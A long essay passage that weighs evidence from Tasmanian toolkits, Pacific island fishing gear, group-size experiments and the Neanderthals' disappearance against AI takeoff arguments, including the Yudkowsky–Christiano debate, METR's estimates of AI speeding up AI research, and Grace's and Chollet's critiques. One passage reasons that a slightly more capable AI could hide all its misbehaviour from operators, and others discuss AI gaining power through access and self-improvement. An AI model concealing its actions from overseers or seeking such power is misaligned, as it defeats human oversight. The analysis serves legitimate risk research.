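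Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excludes children and the elderly and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which leaves 800 to 1,000 learners for each skill. According to the formula, 800 learners can keep improving a skill with a ratio of 7 but will slowly lose one with a ratio of 8. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became finer while other technologies disappeared.

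Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians did better without these things in their climate. In response, Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who also hunted seals on a cold, windy coast but had bows, nets, barbed spears, harpoons with detachable heads and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had contact with the mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. Among 23 foraging groups, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools.

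The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that Tasmanian technology was adequate for Tasmanian conditions, so there was no failure to explain. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) questioned whether much had been lost. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, shell necklaces and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull.

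The fishing evidence is also disputed. Everett Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the record long after fish bones stop. He adds that it would be just as puzzling if people on a coast full of fish had never learned to catch them.

Vaesen and colleagues seem right about the bone points, since people who could make a canoe could surely have sharpened a bone. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolation destroys skills. It is better evidence that a small, isolated population develops fewer of them, but because it is a single case, other causes are hard to rule out.

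The British colonization of Tasmania is much clearer evidence about power. Settlers arrived in 1803, and within about thirty years violence and disease had killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians, though their descendants still live on the island. The settlers did not need better brains to do this, because they had ships, guns and a government behind them, all produced by a network of many millions of people, and they carried diseases new to the Tasmanians.

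### Counting tools

Researchers can also test the model on other islands. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each kind. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16.

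Kline and Boyd report that Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of fishing tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Judging from these two extremes, a population ten times as large has about twice as many kinds of tool. The islands in between follow this pattern less closely. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds. Both had frequent contact with other islands, so contact does not explain the difference.

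In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found a similar link among 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the number of tool parts. But researchers have mostly found no such link among hunter-gatherers. Read argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support Henrich's model.

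Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause. Only two found that population size mattered. Four of the others found that toolkits were related only to environmental risk. The two positive results might reflect specialisation, since larger societies have full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who can master harder skills because they practise more.

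Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that most of the negative studies measured the wrong thing. The model concerns the number of people who learn from one another, which can be far larger than a tribe. One data set treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate cultures, although they spoke the same language, intermarried and held rituals together. Other groups in the sample shared a form of shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the kinds of tools in different American cities, where nobody would expect smaller cities to have fewer.

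They also found that the population figures were inaccurate. Reliable estimates exist for 15 Californian groups, and the source that most of the studies used matched them for only one. It gave 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, compared with 3,900 in the better source. Errors this large could easily hide a real effect.

This is a good defence against the hunter-gatherer results, but it makes the theory harder to test. If nobody has measured how many people learn from one another, supporters can blame any missing correlation on unmeasured contact. Measuring it would also be difficult. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) shows that when many learners copy the same person, the population can behave like a much smaller one.

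Evidence from language avoids part of this problem, because people borrow grammar and basic words from their neighbours less easily than they borrow tools. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages by Lindell Bromham's team, who found that larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. Together with the evidence from the Pacific islands, this makes it likely that population size has some effect, but the effect seems moderate and other influences can easily outweigh it.

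### Do people really copy the best?

Henrich's equation also assumes that everyone learns from the most skilled person in the population. Vaesen and colleagues object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or only what most others did, a larger population brought no advantage.

Henrich and colleagues answer that people usually learn from their parents first and later improve by copying someone better. The Aka of central Africa mostly named a parent when researchers asked who had taught them, but the same study reported that boys and young men learned from great elephant hunters. In Tonga, Adrian Bell studied women learning a new weaving technique. The women copied skilled weavers outside their families, and their results followed the Gumbel curve fairly well. Bell's estimates of α and β suggest that such a skill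 could be lost if the teachers were not good enough.

The model still works if some people learn from their parents instead. If only half the population copies the best person, the critical population should at most double, since that half can maintain the skill by itself. The model fails only if almost nobody learns from anyone outside the family, which seems unlikely for skills where some people are visibly much better than others.

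Another objection is that people who become less skilled need not give up a tool. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a village whose nets used to catch 100 fish a day and now catch 90. The village could keep the nets and make up the difference with other food. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools become useless when one part fails, as a bow does without a good string. Both examples are realistic, so whether a decline in skill leads to the loss of a tool probably depends on the tool.

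Read and Andersson argue in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* that the model has a more basic problem, because it works only if the best individuals reach implausibly high levels of skill. This is a fair worry about the exact numbers, which nobody has measured for most skills, but the simpler point still holds that a larger group offers a better choice of teachers.

### Group size in the laboratory

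In experiments, researchers can set the size of a group and see who learns from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2013 with 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students played a computer game for 15 rounds in groups of two, four, eight or 16. They could draw an arrowhead, which was easy, or a fishing net, which was harder but earned more. They first watched demonstrations of both. In later rounds they could see how well the others had done and choose whom to copy.

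Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* (2013) reports that larger groups developed more effective designs. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on arrowheads, similar to what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. But Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex's team rejected this conclusion in a published reply.

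Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues ran experiments that varied how many teachers each student had. In the first experiment, chains of students learned to recreate a picture with image-editing software, and each student saw the work of either one or five members of the previous generation. Skill rose much more over ten generations in the chains with five teachers. By the end, the worst student in those chains did better than the best student in the others. In the second experiment, an expert taught the first generation to tie rock-climbing knots, and later generations lost the skill more slowly if they had five teachers.

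In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar advantage for larger groups when 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found the opposite with paper planes. The planes flew farther over successive generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when each person saw two or four. People with more examples had better planes to copy, but they may have had too much to remember. Having more people to learn from helps only if learners can tell who is best and take in what that person does.

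When Nature reported the 2013 experiments, Henrich said that for making complex tools "it's better to be social than smart". The experiments show that people of roughly equal ability do better with more teachers, at least on some tasks. None of them varied how smart the participants were, so they don't show that being social matters more than being smart.

### What contact adds

Contact between groups can enlarge the pool of teachers, and it may also let people combine inventions that the groups developed separately. Doubling the number of tools from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models populations that invent tools separately and occasionally exchange migrants. In this model, a small increase in population can increase the number of tools disproportionately. New combinations may also help people produce more food,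 which allows the population to grow further.

This is nearly the opposite of Henrich's model, in which each additional person matters less than the one before. The models differ because Henrich's covers a single skill, while the newer one covers a collection of tools that people can recombine. Constant contact may not be ideal either, since groups that copy everything from each other soon have nothing different left to combine. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) describes the link between population and toolkits as still much debated and notes that it may hold better for food producers than for hunter-gatherers.

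Population size and contact cannot fully explain human success, because a large population helps only a species that already learns well. Chimpanzees were probably as numerous as humans for much of prehistory, but each chimpanzee meets only a few others, and chimpanzees copy less accurately than people do. In Henrich's terms, α/β would be so high for most human skills that no realistic number of chimpanzees could maintain them.

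### Why did Neanderthals disappear?

The replacement of Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, is the closest historical case of one intelligent population displacing another. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. The two groups interbred, so the replacement was not total. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

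If *Homo sapiens* won because its members were individually cleverer, this would be much better evidence for the second species argument than the case of the gorillas, because the losers would have been skilled hunters with fire, clothing and stone-tipped spears. But several other explanations have very different implications for the analogy.

Henrich suggested in 2004 that Neanderthals may have had simpler tools because they lived in smaller and less connected groups, not because they were less intelligent. Later genetic evidence fits this fairly well. In 2022, Laurits Skov and colleagues studied DNA from 13 Neanderthals from two Siberian caves and inferred that they had lived in communities of about 10 to 20 people. In 2024, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a late Neanderthal from southern France whose lineage had apparently not mixed with other Neanderthals for about 50,000 years,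 although some lived within a couple of weeks' walk.

*Homo sapiens* seems to have had wider contacts. Martin Sikora and colleagues reported in 2017 that people buried together at Sunghir in Russia about 34,000 years ago were not closely related, which suggests that their small bands found partners over a large area. In 2011, Paul Mellars and Jennifer French used the number and size of archaeological sites to estimate that *Homo sapiens* in south-western France became about ten times as numerous as the Neanderthals had been. Other archaeologists dispute that figure. If it is roughly right, and 500 Neanderthals were learning from one another, then in Henrich's model they could have maintained skills with a ratio of up to about 6.8, while 5,000 *Homo sapiens* could have maintained skills with a ratio of up to about 9.1.

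But better tools also feed more people, so better technology may have caused the larger population rather than resulted from it. Vaesen and colleagues add that newer genetic estimates put Europe's population at a low point just when more advanced tools appeared there. If group size and contact did decide the outcome, though, one population could displace another without its members being individually smarter. That would weaken the case that human power comes from individual intelligence, but it would give us no reason to feel safe from a large and well-connected rival.

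Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that *Homo sapiens* could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage. In their model, bands die out at random and other bands take their place, regardless of species. New bands of *Homo sapiens* occasionally arrive from Africa, but no new Neanderthal bands arrive. If one of about 100 bands is new, its descendants have about a 1 percent chance of eventually taking over the whole region. If 300 such bands arrive over time, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent.

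Neanderthals might have died out even without competitors. In 2019, Vaesen and three colleagues simulated populations of between 50 and 5,000 Neanderthals over 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. When they added random variation in births and deaths, and the difficulty of finding mates where Neanderthals were sparse, populations of every size could die out.

These models show that chance could have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals, but they do not show that it was the actual cause, and they leave the timing as something of a coincidence. Neanderthals had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, yet they disappeared soon after *Homo sapiens* arrived in large numbers. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species in Indonesia, disappeared at around the same time. If chance was the main cause, the Neanderthals' fate is almost no evidence about the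 link between intelligence and power, and the second species argument is better made without it.

Axel Timmermann (2020) simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* competing across a changing landscape, in a model that included climate, food supply and interbreeding. Sudden climate changes and interbreeding could not by themselves reproduce the Neanderthals' disappearance. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only if *Homo sapiens* was considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

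The advantage need not have been large in each generation. If *Homo sapiens* started as a tenth of the combined population and grew 5 percent faster per generation than the Neanderthals, it would make up 99 percent after about 140 generations, or 3,500 years. A total defeat is therefore poor evidence of a large gap between the two sides. The process could also have been too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice.

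Timmermann's model does not specify where the advantage came from. Better hunting methods, wider sharing of food, more children or more intelligent individuals would all have the same effect. In 2016, William Gilpin, Feldman and Kenichi Aoki modelled a purely cultural version, in which a small group of *Homo sapiens* could displace a larger Neanderthal population if its culture was far enough ahead. Competition therefore supports the existence claim only if the advantage was cognitive in one of the two senses, and it does not show which.

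**Brain genetics.** The best candidate for a difference in individual minds is a gene called TKTL1. Nearly all living people have a version whose protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues put the modern version into developing mouse and ferret brains, which produced more of a type of cell that gives rise to neurons. Lab-grown human brain tissue given the Neanderthal version produced fewer of these cells and fewer neurons. The researchers inferred that *Homo sapiens* probably grew more neurons than Neanderthals in the front part of the cortex.

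Roberto Herai and colleagues objected in 2023 that some people alive today carry the supposedly Neanderthal version. Pinson's team replied that they already knew this, and agreed that these people have no obvious abnormalities. They stood by their findings about developing tissue but said that the effect on the adult brain was a separate question. If people can carry this version without any noticeable effect, the change alone is unlikely to have determined whether a species survived, though many small genetic differences together might have.

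Nobody has shown a link between a few such mutations and the Neanderthals' disappearance. Such a link would be the strongest support the human past could give to the speed claim, because it would connect a tiny change in brains to the loss of a whole human species. The evidence that Neanderthals were few and isolated is much stronger than the evidence that they were less intelligent, and their small numbers and isolation would have made even modest competition dangerous. For now, the Neanderthals better illustrate how little a large brain protects a small, scattered population than how a cleverer species defeats a less clever one.

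## Does the step from ape to human show that a small gain in intelligence can bring a sudden gain in power?

Our ape ancestors' descendants landed on the Moon after a few million years of evolution in which brain size roughly tripled. Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as important evidence that a small change in minds can bring a sudden, large change in power. In 2021, he debated how abruptly AI will transform the world with Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world.

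Natural selection changes a species by adding genes, and it can't add very many in a few million years. It favoured human ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet their descendants could also build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky infers that some fairly simple improvements to a mind raise its ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across one too.

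The 95 percent is a figure of speech, since nobody knows how to measure it. The step also looks more abrupt than it was, because the species in between have died out. *Homo erectus*, with a brain about two-thirds the size of ours, reached Indonesia more than a million years ago and so spread much farther than any living ape. Human power seems to have grown somewhat as brains grew, and far more after brains stopped growing.

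Yudkowsky compares the step from ape to human with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. If every 1,000 neutrons release 999 more, the reaction dies out, but if they release 1,001, it keeps growing. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has about a 22,000th of the neutrons it started with, and the second has about 22,000 times as many as it started with. But after 100 generations, the second has only about 22 percent more than the first. Crossing a threshold can therefore determine where a process ends up without making it fast. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, whereas human ones last decades, which may be why people could cross a threshold for building up culture and still take hundreds of thousands of years to start farming.

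### Christiano's reply

In the study of AI risk, the *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from a useful technology to a world-changing one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. That requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

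In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection favoured whatever helped them leave descendants, rather than skill at technology itself. The trait under selection tends to improve gradually, but other traits can change very quickly when selection starts to favour them. A simple change to an ape's brain might therefore have greatly improved abilities that evolution had not been selecting for. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

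A reader of a later forum discussion compared this to someone who studies physics for years and then learns abstract algebra in a few months. A graph of the person's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because they had been learning a different subject before.

Yudkowsky accepts that evolution did not select for engineering ability but thinks this is beside the point, because evolution still found a small change with enormous effects, which shows that such changes exist. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* adds that natural selection moves in small steps, so a rapid rise in ability suggests that it reached a point where small changes brought large gains. Developers who look for ability directly should be more likely to find such points than evolution was. One commenter replied that selection for general intelligence may have started late, and that ability could have risen steadily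 from then on, though quickly by evolutionary standards.

The fossil record cannot settle this question, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Christiano's reply suggests that developers will find general ability early, in systems that are still weak in other ways, which Yudkowsky calls "very plausibly true". They disagree about what happens when somebody then gives such a system a hundred times as much computing power. Human evolution offers little evidence about this, because nobody could make a human brain a hundred times larger.

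Yudkowsky also gives a reason why power could jump even if ability did not. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it if it misbehaved. An AI with slightly more skill might be able to hide everything, so it would have no such reason and would misbehave. This argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on the comparison between apes and humans.

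His examples from business are less convincing. He asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. But online retail tends to reward one winner, and sudden successes are easy to find when you look only at companies that succeeded.

### Ngo's two questions

In 2020, Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that evolution overlooked a fairly easy way to make animals much better at culture, and the second is that AI developers will not overlook anything comparable. Ngo gave the first a 50 percent chance of being true and the second a 30 percent chance.

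For the first claim, Ngo considered three reasons why chimpanzees have so little culture:

- **Culture was not yet useful (40 percent).** It may pay off only once an animal is already good at other things. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 percent, the skill passes through an average of 20 learners instead of 10 before someone gets it wrong.
- **Evolution missed it (45 percent).** Language is useless to the only animal that has it, and a speaker may gain little by teaching others. This is the explanation that fits Christiano's reply.
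- **It was too complicated (15 percent).** Children's ability to learn language, for example, may depend on many other mental skills that had to evolve first.

The first and third explanations both favour a sudden jump. A reader objected to the first because some skills are harder to pass on than others. An animal that copies slightly better might learn to pass on fishing but still not house-building, so its stock of skills could grow a few at a time. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the simple threshold calculation, which treats every technique as equally hard to pass on.

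Ngo had stronger doubts about AI developers. Researchers largely neglected neural networks, which now underlie almost all advanced AI, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in a 1969 book. If people overlook a good idea while computing power keeps growing, it may have a very large effect when someone tries it. Developers also train AI on whatever they can measure and hope that other abilities follow. Those abilities could then appear as abruptly as human technology did, for much the same reason.

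One reader combined the two probabilities and asked why Ngo was not about 85 percent confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo replied that after such a long chain of arguments, it was no longer clear that they were arguing about the right thing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff.

By his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky on the question, Ngo had developed a version of Christiano's view. He suggested that chimpanzees have much general intelligence but lack a range of small adaptations that would direct it towards learning from others. Those adaptations brought little benefit before there was a culture to learn from. AI systems learn from human language from the start, so later systems cannot make the same large gain. Ngo's view of chimpanzees fits the evidence that apes raised by people do better on social tasks, though none has got far beyond a toddler's level.

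### Fewer mistakes in longer tasks

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, replied in the same discussion that other things besides culture have disproportionate returns. Programming, engineering, strategy and management all involve long chains of reasoning, so a mind that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step might be enormously better at them.

If each step goes wrong with probability e, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

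(1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1 percent error rate per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about one in 23,000. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it is 37 percent. The longest task that a mind can complete half the time is about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step. A small gain in accuracy, from 98 to 99 percent, therefore doubles that length.

Mistakes do less damage in real tasks, because people and AI systems can notice and fix them. Still, this is probably the best argument that a small improvement above the human level could matter a great deal, because it would apply to creatures that already have culture and would not require a second event like the origin of language.

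The length of tasks that AI can finish has grown very fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a programming task by how long it takes a skilled person. Understanding AI reports that the longest tasks AI could finish rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase in a little over three years. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, this length used to double every seven months but has doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models.

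These figures fit Shulman's point, but they do not show a sudden jump. Each model was several times better than the one listed before it, and people had months to notice. Programming is also unusually easy to practise and check.

### What each generation inherits

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that humans' sudden gain in power had a specific cause that AI cannot repeat. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Humans began to pass on some of what they had learned, and learning within a lifetime is much faster than evolution.

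Pope illustrates the difference with rough numbers. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human brains had been learning at this rate all along and did not suddenly become much better. The change came when people found a way to preserve some of what they learned.

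AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions of small ones from scratch and deleting them. Pope concludes that AI developers have no billionfold waste to eliminate, so the jump from ape to human is no evidence at all about AI.

That conclusion goes too far. Pope is probably right that AI training already includes the main change, since models learn from much of what people have written. But Pope's own figures allow for another improvement of the same kind. If people pass on one ten-thousandth of what they learn, a mind that could pass on all of it could pass on up to 10,000 times as much. Much of what a person learns is trivial, so the useful gain would be far smaller, but it could still be large.

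The change was also slower than this account implies. If culture had advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes from the beginning, *Homo sapiens* should not have needed almost 300,000 years to invent farming. Early humans must have passed on much less of what they learned, or lost most of it later.

Yudkowsky accounts for the long delay by calling 10,000 years an eyeblink in evolutionary time and translating it into perhaps a month of AI development. The arithmetic roughly works if we treat the six or seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees as equivalent to 70 years of AI research, because 10,000 years then becomes about 40 days. But there is no good reason to match those two periods. Farming and writing spread gradually on a human scale, at a pace set by how many people there were and how fast they learned rather than by how fast their brains had evolved.

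### Can there be a second step of the same kind?

The best-known argument that the step cannot happen again comes from Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Humans went from having no symbolic language to an advanced one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it, which Vinding calls zero-to-one differences. People can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could do only slightly better. Biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. A chimpanzee cannot understand human science at all, but people can use physics, economics and game theory to work out a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

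Vinding also places the change between early humans and modern ones, as cultural evolution slowly built up language, mathematics and technology. This agrees well with the archaeological record but creates a problem for the argument. Vinding counts the move from no physics to modern physics as a zero-to-one step, and people made it tens of thousands of years after they had language. Someone listing such steps in the Stone Age would have left out writing and science, and a list made today would probably be incomplete too.

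Understanding a rival in general terms also gives little protection against it. A chess player can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose every game to it.

Chess is Vinding's other main example. Elo points measure players' strength. A beginner has about 300, and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, reached 2,882. Vinding cites an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600, which puts the best human much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers also needed four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from novice to world champion. Both comparisons count against the idea that all humans occupy a tiny part of the range of possible ability.

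But a player who is about 700 points weaker scores only about 1.5 percent, so a difference that looks small on the scale means losing almost every game. AI also does not always take decades to cross the human range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

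Whether a second step is possible depends on what AI might have that people lack. **Faster thought** is the easiest advantage to imagine and probably the least like language. It lets a mind do the same things sooner, but only where thinking is what takes the time. If a project is four-fifths thinking and one-fifth waiting for experiments, thinking 10,000 times as fast makes the project just under five times as fast. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped scientists less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Yudkowsky similarly questions the use of designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day when design is no longer the main delay.

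**Direct copying of skills** is a better candidate. A surgeon cannot transfer the skill gained from 20 years of practice, but anyone with a trained AI's files can make another AI with all the same abilities. Language let people pass on what they could put into words, and copying would also pass on what they could not. That is arguably as large a change as the one from each animal learning alone to teaching. However, copying would not by itself produce new knowledge.

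The effect of a much larger working memory is harder to judge. People can keep only a few unrelated things in mind at once, so they write things down. But a person reads a million-line program a page at a time and may never notice that two distant parts conflict. A mind that could attend to the whole program at once might find ideas that no group of people would find, because no one in the group ever has all the pieces in mind together. Nobody knows how many important ideas are like this, so it is unclear whether a larger working memory would make new kinds of discovery possible or only save time.

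### How the predictions have done

Some of these arguments made predictions that people can now check. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still falling well short of full generality. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world ended. He thought such a proof would give an AI no route to decisive power, unlike the ability to design microscopic machines. A proof by AI would therefore be consistent with both views, and it would show that extraordinary mental ability in one field need not bring comparable power.

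Christiano expected weaker AI to have large economic effects before the most powerful systems arrived. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. This fits Christiano's view. But the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years, so his actual test remains open. Yudkowsky's prediction that overall growth would stay on trend has held so far.

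A change in training method did make AI progress faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The acceleration may be limited to tasks with answers that are easy to check. The new method is a modest example of what Yudkowsky had in mind, a fairly simple idea that improved many abilities, but it made the trend steeper without causing a sudden jump.

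The sharpest disagreement was about AI that improves AI. Christiano wrote that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky thought the time between the two might be a month, or even an hour.

The mediocre stage seems to have arrived. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI ability, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

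Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

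Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers must get roughly ten times as much done to double the overall rate of AI progress. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the estimate to roughly tenfold. This suggests that a very large gain in research ability can produce only a moderate gain in progress, which counts somewhat against a sudden takeoff. But Cotra also points out that the gains could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence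 within a year.

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, by contrast found no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains partly to AI that helps improve AI, in an interview reported by the Chinese news article *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (观点新媒体, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or the report's measures missed something.

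AI still seems poor at the most original part of AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement. The test covered only one technique, but it suggests that AI has so far helped research more by speeding up known kinds of work than by producing new ideas.

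So far, Christiano has been right that a stage of mediocre AI would come first. By METR's estimate, this stage has already lasted longer than a month, which counts against Yudkowsky's more extreme timings but not against a takeoff over a year or two. Gradual progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

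The human past is little help in judging how fast AI will gain power. If the gain is sudden, the most likely cause is AI that builds better AI, and nothing like that happened between apes and humans. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about almost everything else on this question, but both point out that people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

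## Does the cultural explanation weaken or strengthen the analogy for AI?

Critics of the second species argument say that if people control gorillas because of what human societies know, an AI whose only advantage is that it can outthink any one person would still lack most of what made humans dominant. But AI systems may also be much better than people at storing and sharing knowledge, in which case the cultural explanation makes them look more dangerous.

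### The Stone Age genius

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and the people who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob also has banks and instant messaging to help him coordinate with other people, whereas Alice had at best an occasional gathering of several tribes.

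Within one society, intelligence seems to matter much less. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and adds that today's geniuses live much like everyone else. An AI only as clever as a person would therefore need something like Bob's connections to society before it could do much better than Alice. Even an AI twice as clever as anyone would not have technology twice as good, because each person contributes almost nothing to the technology they use, and doubling that contribution would make little difference.

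Grace's best example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. Grace thinks that anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than a person to make better weapons by itself is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. That figure overstates how many people did the thinking, since most of them built and ran factories, but a brilliant AI would have needed those factories too.

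Grace allows for exceptions in fields where few people work or where the best person matters most. A society may be no better than its best member at problems that have to fit inside one mind. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve a ten, even by working together. The first AI that can would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but still ahead of all humanity.

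Power also depends on what other people allow. A person's power today varies enormously depending on whether they have a job, money, citizenship or high office. An AI may have none of these. If a company sells the AI's work, the company gets the money and its customers get the benefit, so the AI adds to the shared stock of knowledge without gaining much power. Grace sees no more reason for an AI to build a private stock of knowledge than for a household to invent its own technology.

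This is a real limit, but people can remove it. An AI is more useful to its owner if it has access to bank accounts, computers and staff, so owners have a reason to grant that access. Grace accepts that AI systems might gain power in the long run even if they start with little.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argues in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that human intelligence lies mostly in civilization, with its books, mathematics and computers. In his view, a single brain is one module in this larger system, and only civilization as a whole can build an AI more intelligent than a person. He infers that such an AI could not build a better one by itself, any more than a person could, but would join a long-running process of improvement.

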